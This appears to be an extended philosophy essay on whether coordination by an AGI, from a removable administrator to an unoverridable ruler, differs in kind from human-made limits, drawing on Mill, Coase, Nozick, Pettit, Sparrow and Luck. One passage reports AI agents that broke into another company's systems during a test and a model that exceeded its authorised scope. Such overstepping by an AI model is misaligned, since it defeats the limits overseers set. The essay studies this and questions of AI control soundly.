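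If the fine is justified because it keeps the air clean, the AGI's fine is justified equally well. But if the fine is partly justified because the people who pay it helped set it, as in Hardin's formula of mutual coercion, then the AGI's fine lacks that part of the justification, even if the fine is tiny. So the relation test turns much of the dispute into a question about ordinary politics: did voters' consent help justify the cap, or was it only a convenient way of getting a good one?

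The objection that unchecked power is itself a loss of freedom depends on the relation test, as does the complaint that an AGI is not one of us. The first objection draws on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination.

A relation that differs in kind may still be worth entering. A patient under anaesthetic can't argue with the surgeon, as they could with a doctor who offered them a prescription. Most people accept this when they need an operation, though they agree to it beforehand and expect to wake up.

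### One more option, or the power to choose

Suppose a town has 30 bylaws, each of which takes away an option. If the council passes another, the residents lose one more option. If the residents lose the power to pass and repeal bylaws, they may still have the same options the next day, but someone else will decide about those options from then on. An AGI that meets the level test has taken over this power.

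A continuity theorist can also put a value on the power to repeal a rule. It is worth the harm that people avoid by repealing rules that turn out badly. If an AGI made far fewer mistakes than voters do, people would seldom need this power, and it might be worth quite little.

But people would be making this trade-off only once. Suppose they value their self-government at 100 this year and accept an AGI's offer of benefits worth 150 in exchange for governing them permanently. If they or their children value self-government at 1,000 in 20 years, they can no longer take it back. With an ordinary cap, voters can reconsider the trade-off at every election. Part of the case for many limits is that people can change them if they prove too burdensome, and that argument doesn't apply to a ruler nobody can overrule. Mill gave a similar reason for refusing to let people sell themselves into slavery.

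Three of the main objections to an AGI coordinator rely on the level test. The first is that its mandate would expand beyond externalities, because whoever decides what counts as harm to others also sets the terms of every later bargain. The second is that people would no longer govern themselves, though this objection also relies on the relation test if the complaint is that the new lawmaker isn't human. The third is that nobody could undo the delegation.

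An AGI administrator doesn't meet the level test if people can revoke its mandate in practice. An AGI with final authority does, but many arrangements are possible between the two.

### A ladder from the smoke ordinance

A continuity theorist can build a ladder from a rule that nobody minds to the one that critics fear:

| Rung | Who sets the limit | How people can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Town smoke ordinance | An elected council | Vote out the council, or move |
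| National emissions cap | A parliament | Vote out the government |
| Treaty with a secretariat | Member states, while the secretariat runs the system | Persuade the other members, or withdraw |
| AGI that humans can override | The AGI, within its mandate | Vote to override or dismiss it |
| AGI that humans cannot override | The AGI | They can't |

The last step can be divided into smaller ones, even though it looks large. Suppose 100 parties can override the AGI if 51 of them vote to, and they then raise the requirement one vote at a time to 100. The final increase, to 101 votes, makes an override impossible.

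Now suppose the AGI has done so badly that each party has a 90 percent chance of voting against it. If the parties decide independently of one another, which real governments wouldn't, the chance of an override is as follows:

| Votes required | Chance that the override succeeds |
|---|---|
| 51 | Almost 100% |
| 85 | 96% |
| 90 | 58% |
| 95 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.003% |
| 101 | 0 |

Requiring one more vote to remove a bad ruler never lowers the parties' chance of success by more than about 13 percentage points. Yet they are almost certain to succeed under the lowest requirement and have no chance under the highest. In law, the break comes between requiring 100 votes and requiring 101. In practice, the parties lose nearly all their power as the requirement rises from 85 to 95, and there is little point in singling out one vote in that range.

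Small steps can add up to a difference of kind even if no single step seems to make one. The ancient sorites, or heap, argument would conclude instead that the two ends must be of the same kind, because no step changes the kind of arrangement. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, gives the example of 1,000 people in a line, each a millimetre shorter than the one before. The first is 2.5 metres tall and the last about 1.5 metres. A millimetre doesn't seem able to make the difference between being tall and not being tall, but the first person is tall and the last isn't. Words such as "tall" can have clear cases at both ends without a clear border between them, and "self-governing" is probably another such word.

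The ladder doesn't prove a difference of kind either. A similar ladder leads from a cap of 100 tonnes to a cap of 50, one tonne at a time, and both ends are caps. A sharp boundary wouldn't prove a difference of kind any more than a blurred one would. The law may let people drive on their seventeenth birthday and not the day before, but the birthday doesn't make them a different kind of driver.

From a town's rules to an international treaty, each person's share of influence shrinks enormously, but people acting together can still change the rule. When coordination is delegated to an AGI, they lose that joint power as well, and this loss would make the difference one of kind.

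### Nozick's slave

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, didn't think that joint power made much difference. His *The Tale of the Slave* (1974) asks the reader to imagine being a slave in nine successive cases. The master is brutal at first, but he becomes kinder, shares out work fairly, and then requires only three days' labour a week. In the fifth case he lets his slaves work in the city if they send him three-sevenths of their wages, but he keeps the power to recall them, change the share, and forbid risky activities such as mountain climbing.

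The master then lets 10,000 other slaves vote on all these matters, but not you. Next you may join their discussions. After that they promise to count your vote if they tie, though they never have. In the ninth case they add your vote to theirs. Nozick asks which step made it no longer the tale of a slave.

The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) reads the tale as an attack on this way of governing for violating rights. Long (2008), in *A Heap of Slavery*, takes the intended answer to be that none of the steps ended the slavery. He argues that the tale is more than a heap argument, in which each pebble makes the pile a bit more like a heap. The reader is supposed to see that no step makes the slave any freer, because slavery has nothing to do with how kindly the master behaves.

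If Nozick is right, a democratic world government and an unremovable AGI differ less than most people think, because both are masters. That supports part of the continuity view, since the AGI is then no worse in kind than a parliament. But it does so by making the parliament illegitimate too, and the continuity view needs the limits a parliament imposes to be justified.

The tale also fits some tempting versions of AGI rule uncomfortably well. An AGI that listened to everyone and then decided for itself would put humanity in the position of the slave who may speak but not vote. Nozick adds that a single master could let his slave decide any matter about which the master was completely indifferent. An AGI might likewise let people keep holding elections on matters about which it was indifferent.

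His argument is weaker against democracy, because it looks only at what one voter can do. Even if the 10,000 others voted by tossing coins, they would tie only about 0.8 percent of the time, so your vote would hardly ever decide anything. But the same is true of everyone else's vote. By the ninth case, the people who live under the rules make them, and nobody outside the group can change the share of wages it takes. That change matters on the level test, even though no individual has gained much control. But this holds only if the old master has given up his power for good, because if he could take the vote away again, the slaves would be voting only with his permission.

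### When every step looks like an improvement

People might also climb the ladder because each rung looks better than the last. Suppose they give up a little control over the rules at each step and get much more coordination in return. If every step is an improvement, it seems the top must be better than the bottom, even if people have no control left there.

This is a spectrum argument. In the best-known example, Derek Parfit started with ten billion people who all have excellent lives. A much larger population whose lives are slightly worse seems better, and a still larger one with slightly worse lives seems better again. After enough steps, we reach a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and by this reasoning it should be better than the first. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

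In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes a version about pain that he has put to thousands of people in lectures. He estimates that more than 95 percent prefer a pain to a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. But more than 95 percent also prefer a very long life with 16 mosquito bites a month to one with 15 bites a month and two years of torture. These answers conflict, because repeatedly making the pain slightly milder and much longer eventually reduces the torture to something no more intense than one extra bite a month. If each change makes things worse, the torture should have been the better choice.

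The conflict depends on transitivity, the principle that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Temkin used to argue that people should reject this principle. He now says they have to reject either transitivity or one of the two judgements, and that there is no agreement about which.

Parfit denied that his argument was a version of the heap argument, because removing a grain of sand supposedly makes no difference, while each of his steps makes things better. Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, doubts that this is enough to separate the two kinds of argument, although he thinks they differ in other ways. Thomas shows that at least some spectrum arguments do arise from vagueness. There may be a step that is not an improvement, even though it is indeterminate which one. A critic of the AGI could therefore reject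 the end of the sequence without being able to name the step where things went wrong.

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) suggest that some steps in Parfit's sequence are only "almost better", and a chain of such steps need not lead to something better. Others say that some neighbouring options are incommensurable, in which case the sequence need not lead to something better either.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have a more surprising result, and their figures fit the ladder nicely. Suppose a decade of human self-government is worth 5, a decade under an AGI that people can override is worth 3, and a decade under one that they can't is worth 2. Each further decade under the same arrangement adds half as much as the one before:

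| Arrangement | One decade | Two decades | Three decades | Never reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human self-government | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| AGI that people can override | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| AGI that people cannot override | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Three decades under the AGI that people can override are better than one decade of self-government, and three decades under the AGI that they can't override are better than one decade under the AGI that they can. But no number of decades under the AGI that they can't override is better than a single decade of self-government, because their total value never reaches 4. Going from self-government to the AGI that people can't override therefore involves a loss that no amount of extra time makes up for, even though extra time makes up for the loss at each step.

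The figures are artificial, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say of their own example. The two philosophers also prove that a milder kind of break has to come somewhere, at a step where enough of the better thing is worth more than any amount of the next one down. In the table, two decades of self-government are worth 7.5, more than any number of decades under the AGI that people can override. Knutsson reports that Arrhenius finds it implausible that such a break could come between things that differ only slightly, while Rabinowicz isn't worried by it.

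This affects how people should judge a gradual handover. Temkin points out that someone choosing among seven cars often compares two at a time and discards the loser, which is safe only if "better" is transitive. Governments that expand an AGI's powers one treaty at a time would be using the same shortcut, comparing each treaty with the one before it. To know whether they still wanted the final arrangement, they would have to compare it directly with the first while they could still go back.

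## Whether the mandate could stay limited to externalities

An AGI that limited only carbon emissions, habitat loss and resource depletion would have a fairly small job. But the reason for giving it the job is that these are externalities, and almost everything people do has some effect on others. A mandate to deal with externalities might therefore cover nearly everything.

### Diet, travel, children and rival AI systems

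Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas compared the climate effects of private choices in *The climate mitigation gap* (2017). These are their averages for developed countries, in tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases:

| Choice | Tonnes saved |
|---|---|
| Eating a plant-based diet | 0.8 a year |
| Skipping one return flight across the Atlantic | 1.6 |
| Living without a car | 2.4 a year |
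| Having one fewer child | 58.6 a year |

The figure for a child is so large because it includes descendants. The method assigns a parent half of each child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, and so on, and spreads the total over the parent's life. It also assumes that people go on emitting at current rates. Paul Murtaugh and Michael Schlax, who devised the method, found in 2009 that the total for an American parent was more than 90% lower if emissions declined quickly.

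A coordinator that ranked private decisions by their external costs would start with the decision to have a child, which is probably the last one most people would want it to regulate. Governments have regulated this decision without AI. From about 1980 until 2015, China limited most urban couples to one child because its leaders thought population growth would hold the country back. Officials enforced the limit with fines, and sometimes with forced abortions and sterilisations.

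An emissions limit doesn't have to regulate family size. If each person will pay for their own emissions, charging their parents as well counts the same tonnes twice. An authority can cap carbon where coal, oil and gas are extracted or imported, which makes fuel more expensive for everyone who uses it. Nobody has to record who flew to New York or who had a third child. Diet is somewhat harder because cattle produce methane in the field, but a charge per animal at the farm would still let people choose what they eat.

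This works for carbon, but a coordinator responsible for all externalities would still have reasons to look at the flight, since travellers spread infections, and at the child, who will take up a place at school but may later pay taxes or cure a disease. Nobody knows how to add up such effects, or even whether the total is good or bad overall. So a coordinator could leave diet, travel and children alone if its mandate listed particular gases, but probably not if it covered externalities in general.

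Building a rival AI system is different, because a single dangerous system could do more damage than anyone could pay for afterwards. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* lists slowing AI research as a problem that needs global coordination. It describes a proposal by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would monitor compliance with a worldwide law against AI research.

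An AGI coordinator could hardly ignore this risk. But a new system might also be the one people wanted to replace the coordinator with, so the AGI would have a stake in deciding whether that system was a threat. Even a well-meaning AGI could mistake a competitor for a threat. That is a good reason to leave this decision to a human institution, whatever else the AGI administers.

### Mill's reply

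Mill raised the objection himself in *On Liberty*: "No person is an entirely isolated being." Someone who ruins their health or wastes their property hurts the people who depend on them, uses up some of the community's resources and sets a bad example. The objection gets stronger if hurt feelings count as harm. The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation* repeats the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff's point that having a meat-eater in the community may cause a principled vegetarian as much pain as a blow to the face.

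Mill admitted that private conduct affects other people, but he thought this alone was not enough to justify a law. In his view, society may stop people from injuring "certain interests" of others that ought to count as rights, and may require everyone to do a fair share of the work of protecting society. He wouldn't punish anyone simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. Society may step in where there is definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to a person or the public. If someone merely makes themselves less useful, without breaking a duty or hurting anyone in particular, Mill thought society should put up with the inconvenience for the sake of freedom.

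The political theorist J. C. Rees later distinguished affecting other people from affecting their interests. The meat-eater's dinner upsets the vegetarian but takes away nothing to which the vegetarian has a right. Carbon emissions, however, create a definite risk to the public, even if nobody can say whom a particular driver hurt. So Mill's reply allows an emissions cap but rules out banning meat because it offends vegetarians.

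Mill also showed what happens without this restriction. The secretary of the Alliance, an association that wanted to outlaw the sale of alcohol, claimed a right to legislate whenever another person's social act invaded his "social rights". He said the drink trade did this by causing disorder, creating misery that he was taxed to relieve, and surrounding him with moral dangers. An economist could call each of these an externality. Mill replied that the principle would justify any violation of liberty, because it gave each person a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they should.

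Mill used Sunday laws as an example of a reasonable coordination rule that people tried to stretch. He accepted that the law might enforce a common day of rest, because if everyone worked on Sundays they would do seven days' work for six days' wages. This is the same trap as in the emissions example. But campaigners also wanted to stop Sunday trains and keep museums closed, which the argument about wages did not justify.

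A more respectable version of the Alliance's claim is possible today. Perrier defines an "autonomy externality" as an effect on someone's welfare that no price, assigned right or institutional protection accounts for. Perrier focuses mainly on effects on attention, beliefs and how preferences form. For example, a company might use an AGI to shape what its customers want. That is a real danger, and people might well want a coordinator to deal with it. But newspapers, sermons and parents also shape what people believe and want, so a mandate that covered all such effects would cover most of what people say to one another.

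James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and critic of Mill, didn't think any simple principle could settle where compulsion should stop. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993), he wanted to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion case by case. An AGI instructed to minimise harmful externalities would do roughly the same. But even Stephen wanted the law to respect privacy. He compared regulating family life to pulling an eyelash out of a man's eye with tongs, which might put out the eye but would never get hold of the eyelash.

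An AGI, however, might be able to intervene more precisely. Mill's strongest argument against public interference in private life was that the public would probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. Premise 4 assumes a more effective coordinator, which removes some of the best reasons for leaving people alone, including this one. Mill's claim that competent adults are the final judges of their own concerns, even when somebody else knows better, would still apply. People would have to write that claim into the mandate, because an AGI wouldn't necessarily arrive at it by adding up costs and benefits.

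### Who is harming whom

Even with a list of protected interests, somebody has to decide what to do when two of them conflict. Suppose a rancher's third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops on the farm next door. Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that the harm is reciprocal. The rancher would harm the farmer by keeping the steer, but protecting the farmer would harm the rancher, who would lose whatever the steer would have earned. Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, quotes Coase's conclusion that the problem is "to avoid the more serious harm", and adds that calling the rancher the culprit doesn't settle whether the meat or the crops are worth more.

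If bargaining cost nothing, the same thing would happen to the steer whoever held the right. Suppose the steer would earn $4 and do $3 of damage. A rancher who had to pay for the damage would pay the $3 and keep the steer, and a farmer with no right to compensation wouldn't offer enough to have it removed. If the steer would earn only $2, it would be removed in both cases. The rancher would remove it to avoid paying $3, or the farmer would pay the rancher, say, $2.50 to remove it.

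But Coase called the assumption of free bargaining very unrealistic. If arranging a deal costs more than $1, the steer that earns $2 stays only if the rancher, rather than the farmer, has the right. A global coordinator is attractive because billions of people can't easily bargain with one another, so its decisions about rights would often determine who does what.

Suppose a herder's cattle emit methane and an islander's village is slowly flooding. An AGI instructed to prevent harm to others would harm the herder by restricting grazing or the islander by allowing it. It would have to decide whether the herder has a right to graze cattle or the islander has a right to a dry house. Everyone can see that such a decision is political when a parliament makes it, but people might take it for a technical finding if an AGI made it while working out what counts as "harm".

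Perrier's model suggests a way to divide responsibility between human legislatures and an AGI. In the model, people can trade some rights at a price, while other rights stay fixed. The model can show that a market is efficient given the fixed rights, but those rights are inputs to the model, and an outcome that is efficient under one set of institutions may be worse than what another set would make possible. Similarly, human legislatures could decide which rights people hold, and an AGI could administer limits that respect them. The continuity view is much more plausible with this division than without it.

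### Prices, caps and commands

How much autonomy people lose depends partly on the form of the limit. Suppose two factories emit 10 tonnes each, and an authority wants to halve the total. The newer factory can cut emissions at a cost of 5 per tonne, and the older one at 30 per tonne. If the authority orders each to cut 5 tonnes, the cuts cost 25 + 150 = 175. If it charges 20 for each tonne emitted, the newer factory cuts all 10 of its tonnes for 50, and the older one keeps emitting and pays the charge. Total emissions halve in both cases, but the cuts cost 125 less under the charge. A cap with tradable allowances would give the same result, and the authority wouldn't have to guess the right price.

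The price also lets the owners choose how to respond. The older factory could fit a filter, change its fuel, close on Fridays or just pay. An order to fit a particular filter would take that choice away. Coase warned that authorities would enforce general regulations even where those regulations were clearly inappropriate. He also doubted that pollution taxes were a good general remedy, partly because a farmer can sometimes avoid the damage at less cost, for example by leaving a strip of land unplanted.

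A carbon price has the same advantage for people at home. It makes beef more expensive, but a cook can still choose to buy less of it, spend less on something else or simply pay more, whereas a ban on beef leaves only the option of eating something else.

But a price can be so high that it works like a command. Based on the figures from Wynes and Nicholas, a carbon price of $100 a tonne would mean paying about $80 a year for not eating a plant-based diet and $5,860 a year for having a child. A rich couple might hardly notice the charge for a child, but it would come close to prohibiting a poor couple from having one.

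Using prices doesn't keep a mandate small either. An AGI could put a modest, carefully calculated price on noise, gossip and bad manners, until people were paying for most of what they did. Prices are also unsuitable for some acts. Krier, who would like to replace many bans with prices, says the state must prohibit acts that create catastrophic risks, such as a man-made pandemic. So an AGI coordinator that used prices wherever it could would still need the power to prohibit some acts.

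### Rules that nobody can break

An operator in the EU's emissions trading system can emit more than its allowances cover and pay a penalty. An AGI that controlled the operator's furnace could instead shut it down when the allowances ran out, so the operator couldn't break the rule and no penalty would be needed.

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain discussed this kind of "perfect enforcement" in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), where he worried about devices that stay connected to the companies that sell them. In 2006 a Texas court found that EchoStar, a satellite television company, had infringed a patent, and ordered it to disable the recording function in most of the video recorders already in its customers' homes. An appeal court suspended the order, but the company could have carried it out remotely. Zittrain thought people's ability to disobey was a useful check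 on bad laws, because a government that needs some cooperation from the public has to take people's objections seriously.

Some of those objections have changed history. In 1930, Gandhi walked to the coast at Dandi and picked up salt, which was illegal because the British government of India controlled its production and sale. Tens of thousands of people went to jail for joining the campaign, and the arrests drew the world's attention to the law. If a machine had kept everyone away from the salt, there would have been no campaign. Civil disobedience requires a law people can break openly and a penalty they can choose to accept.

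Roger Brownsword, a legal scholar, has a different worry about what he calls technological management, which means designing products and places so that people can't do what the rules forbid. In his example, members of a golf club damage the greens with their carts. The club could ask them to keep off, or it could buy carts that stop automatically. With the automatic carts, everyone keeps off the greens, but nobody does so out of consideration for other players. Brownsword fears that if a community manages everything this way, its members will have few chances to do the right thing because it is right.

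The reply is that people already accept many barriers they can't get past. Concrete posts keep cars off pavements, speed limiters hold heavy lorries in the EU to 90 kilometres an hour, and many photocopiers won't copy banknotes. Hardly anyone thinks a bank vault wrongs burglars by denying them the chance to choose not to steal. Brownsword himself is more willing to accept technological management when it protects the basic conditions people need to live and act, and a stable climate seems to be one of them.

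This argument is convincing for any single barrier but less so for thousands. A vault leaves people many other opportunities to be honest, but an AGI could remove most of those too. People can also campaign against the posts on their street, and the council can dig them up.

However, an AGI could be effective without making violations impossible. In the emissions example, a fine of 20 was enough if inspectors caught more than 49 percent of violators. If an AGI caught all of them, a fine of 10 would be enough, because breaking the treaty gains a party only 9.8. A party that strongly objected to the rule could then break it publicly in protest and pay the 10. But perfect detection would end secret disobedience, which has sometimes mattered more than public disobedience, as when families hid people from a murderous government.

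### Giving the AGI a short list

One way to keep an AGI out of people's private lives is to give it a narrow mandate. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* argues that the more urgently people want a central authority, the more serious they should be about narrowing its mandate. It borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined a world of small, very different nations under UniGov, a global institution that makes sure people can leave the nation they live in. The post attributes the IAEA's success to a similarly narrow mandate, and says the agency's credibility would collapse if activists used it to promote feminism in Iran. As a test of sincerity, it proposes that people who want a new global agency should be willing to abolish an existing central one.

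The post's main example of failure suggests that narrow mandates don't stay narrow. The post says the US Constitution gave the federal government a short list of powers, and that Franklin Roosevelt used the Great Depression as a pretext to exceed them. That is a very partisan account of the New Deal. But if it is even partly right, a written constitution with courts to enforce it wasn't enough to keep the government within those powers in an emergency.

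A narrow purpose may also require broad powers. To guarantee that everyone could leave, UniGov would have to deal with governments that confiscate passports, employers who keep workers in debt, and parents who never tell their children there is anywhere else to go.

The Montreal Protocol has a better safeguard because it controls only listed chemicals. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, but adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016, members agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, which do almost no damage to the ozone layer but warm the climate. That amendment extended the ozone treaty into climate policy, but only for the countries that ratified it.

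People could give an AGI the same kind of mandate, covering a list of gases, fish stocks and habitats, and let only human governments extend the list. The disadvantage is that if the AGI discovered that an unlisted chemical was dangerous, it could warn people but would have to wait for them to act. Those who think this would be too slow are asking for a coordinator with a much larger mandate than in the familiar examples.

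A list would also be of little use if the AGI ignored it, and some recent systems have exceeded their authority. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

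These findings show that capable systems can pursue a task by means that nobody authorised, so writing down a limit isn't enough to enforce it. They are much weaker evidence about a future coordinator, which would be a different system doing different work, perhaps after developers had solved this problem. They also don't settle whether coordination by an AGI would differ in kind, because that question is about an AGI assumed to be well-meaning and competent. Even a perfectly obedient AGI could regulate families and sermons if its mandate were badly worded, for example by giving it authority over all externalities.

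### Letting AI agents bargain

Krier would reduce the need for a central authority by giving individuals AI agents that bargain for them. He thinks AGI should not be imagined as a single all-knowing planner, because planners lack the local knowledge that people reveal through their choices. When he lived in London, his neighbourhood kept cars out at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants. With AI agents, taxis could pay to cut through and emergency journeys could be free. If a factory wanted to emit more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and demand a common price.

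When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, some homeowners might hold out for an absurd amount. Krier suggests that each homeowner privately state the least they would accept, and that software combine the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He would also consider taxing people on the value they claim. At a rate of 1 percent, someone who valued their house at $10 million to block the development would owe $100,000 a year.

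His proposal for sugar shows that a smaller government doesn't always mean more privacy, because it would give insurers a much larger role in people's diets as the state's role shrank. Instead of taxing sugar, he would have a health insurer's agent look at what a person eats, estimate the future cost, and offer a discount if the person let their own agent discourage sugary purchases. A sugar tax doesn't require anyone to know what a particular person eats, but the insurer's offer does. The offer would be voluntary, but if most people accepted, insurers might start to treat refusal as a sign of bad habits and charge more for it.

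Easier bargaining would also help people with bad intentions. A commenter on a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, points out that the same tools make collusion highly efficient. Two power companies could fix their prices as quickly as the residents could form their coalition.

Someone also has to decide who starts with which rights. Krier would begin with the rights that centuries of court decisions have established. That is sensible within a country, but no comparable body of law settles how much each country may emit. If the world followed the halibut scheme and based shares on past use, the countries that had polluted most would get the most. Equal shares per person would favour poor countries with large populations. Krier acknowledges that later bargaining can't make the starting allocation fair, since a poor farmer might sell the right to pollute for a low price just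 because he needs the cash.

Finally, somebody has to enforce the deals. Krier thinks automated escrow, where a program holds the money until both sides have done their part, could replace many lawsuits, with the state's courts behind it. But he also credits the economist Daron Acemoglu with the argument that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later, because no one outside can enforce a contract against them. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage abuse. An AGI that enforced deals between countries could promise to enforce only the bargains people had made, but they might have no way of holding it to that promise.

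## Whether unchecked power is a loss of freedom in itself

Suppose an AGI promised to enforce only the bargains people had made, and kept its promise for a century. Some philosophers would say that the people under it were still unfree, because only its own good will kept it from breaking the promise. If they are right, an unchecked AGI meets the relation test, and premise 5 (that it doesn't matter who does the coordinating) is false.

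### Pettit on domination

Philip Pettit is the leading contemporary defender of republicanism, a theory of freedom that goes back to the Roman contrast between a citizen and a slave. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the person doing it doesn't have to consider the interests or opinions of those it affects. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", so domination now means being subject to a power of interference that one doesn't control, whether or not anyone uses it.

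*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) illustrates this with marriage in nineteenth-century Britain and America, where law and custom gave husbands wide discretion to use force against their wives or confine them. A kind husband did neither, and his wife may have been much better off than a cruel husband's wife. But she could do as she liked only while he remained kind, so on Pettit's account he dominated her just as a cruel husband would have.

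People can also face interference without domination. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes someone who wants to drink less and so gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet, making the friend promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. If the friend refuses to return it sooner, that is interference, but on terms the drinker set. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, notes that freedom in this sense is both more and less than the absence of interference.

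Pettit models good government on the drinks cabinet. A state needs the power to fine and imprison people in order to protect them from one another, but it could also use that power to dominate them. Pettit thinks it leaves them free only if they control it, through elections and courts in ordinary times and through protest, civil disobedience and finally revolution if the government ignores them. They must be able to "more or less effectively contest" its decisions. On this view, an emissions cap that people can contest in this way takes away an option without making anyone unfree.

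No protection is perfect, so Pettit proposes the "eyeball test" to decide how much is enough. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. A tenant who laughs at the landlord's jokes because the lease is up for renewal would fail the test. So would a skipper who keeps quiet about a quota for fear that the AGI might cut it further.

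### Sparrow's pets

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) applies this theory to superintelligent machines. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we're lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many researchers have tried to work out how to make such a machine friendly. Sparrow thinks the main problem would remain even if they succeeded, because we would still be in the position of pets, though with a kind owner.

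Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence that interfered only when it was in people's interests would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. He takes more seriously the suggestion that the machine could ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, acting as an executive instead of a legislature. He agrees that AI can be a useful tool for reaching goals that people have set. But he says citizens are free only if their government is "hostage to reason", which means it has to listen to their arguments and lose its power if it fails to convince them. He sees their ability to overthrow it as their ultimate check on its power.

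That check would be gone. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any humans who tried to limit its power, which is why they want it to be friendly. It would consult people only if it chose to.

Sparrow says that a guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone wouldn't keep people free, because it still could if it wanted to. It would have to be *unable* to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with one would count as an agent. Building in fixed motives would also be dangerous, because the machine's idea of people's interests might not match their own.

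Pettit's theory may leave more room than Sparrow does for an AGI that doesn't dominate people. Simpson reports that Pettit accepts an internal check on someone's will if it disables them, as a phobia does. Someone too terrified of heights to go onto a roof doesn't threaten the people up there. Similarly, an AGI that was unable to act outside its mandate might not dominate people outside that mandate, but one that merely disapproved of doing so would. Building such an inability into an AGI is a very hard engineering problem.

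Sparrow expects people under a superintelligence to fail the eyeball test badly. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them, and would struggle to plan while worrying about how it might respond. He concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it.

But he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed". So his argument passes the relation test, but he doesn't try to make it pass the value test. A continuity theorist could accept that much and then argue about what counts as spectacular.

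The argument also holds only if people can't stop the machine. An AGI that ran quotas about as well as an excellent fisheries ministry might be no harder to dismiss than the ministry. Sparrow's objection clearly applies to an AGI with final authority, but it applies to an AGI administrator only if people couldn't dismiss the AGI in practice.

### Luck's reply

Morgan Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity but denies that this settles whether to want one. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reduces Sparrow's case to an argument that runs roughly as follows:

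- People should want to be free.
- If they want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
- A friendly superintelligence would dominate them.
- So they should not want one to exist.

Luck then puts God in the place of the superintelligence. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a being would also be perfectly good, since it would always know the best action and nothing irrational would stop it from taking it. It might never intervene in the world, but it could. Sparrow's reasons all seem to apply to God too. God's goodness doesn't give people control over God, nobody could overthrow God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone Sparrow convinces should apparently hope God doesn't exist, even if they believe God does.

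Luck expects many people to find this conclusion hard to accept, but some atheists would welcome it. In *The Last Word* (1997), the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. Also, people didn't choose to live under God's power, but they would have to decide to put an AGI in charge, and could instead choose someone they could dismiss. A believer could therefore consistently be glad that God exists and refuse to build an AGI to play a similar role.

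Luck's other argument is secular. He imagines that humanity builds a friendly superintelligence that can't act against human interests. New technologies make people decadent, and to protect their luxuries they attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. They destroy or subjugate all other sentient life. In a second future, events are the same until a superintelligence that *can* act against human interests stops the attack. That machine dominates humanity, yet Luck thinks the second future is plainly better.

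It is hard to disagree with him about that. But the aliens are outsiders who had no part in humanity's decision, so the machine is preventing harm to others, which Mill would have allowed. The example supports giving an AGI the power to stop an atrocity, but gives much less support to unchecked power over fishing, farming and everything else, since a ruler could have the first without the second. A republican could also agree that the second future is better and still think humanity's loss of freedom is bad.

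Luck does count it as a drawback. He thinks people should want "optimal" rather than maximum freedom, meaning as much as they can have under a power that would override them only when that was right. Overriding someone itself has a downside, so preventing a wrong doesn't always justify it. For example, he would want someone to stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child a little too harshly.

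Parenting also gives him an everyday case of justified domination. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argued in 2021 that parents inevitably have power they could misuse without anyone finding out. Removing that power, she argued, would take so much supervision that children would lose intimacy and adequate care, which matter more than freedom from domination. So she recommends raising children with as little domination as possible.

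Luck says he isn't comparing adults with children, who are vulnerable in ways that most adults are not. He uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. It does show that, but parents have less power than the AGI in Sparrow's argument. Neighbours can report a violent parent, courts can take the child away, and most children eventually leave home. Gheaus's standard also seems to count against an unchecked AGI, because people who wanted the least dominating form of global coordination would try treaties and a removable administrator first.

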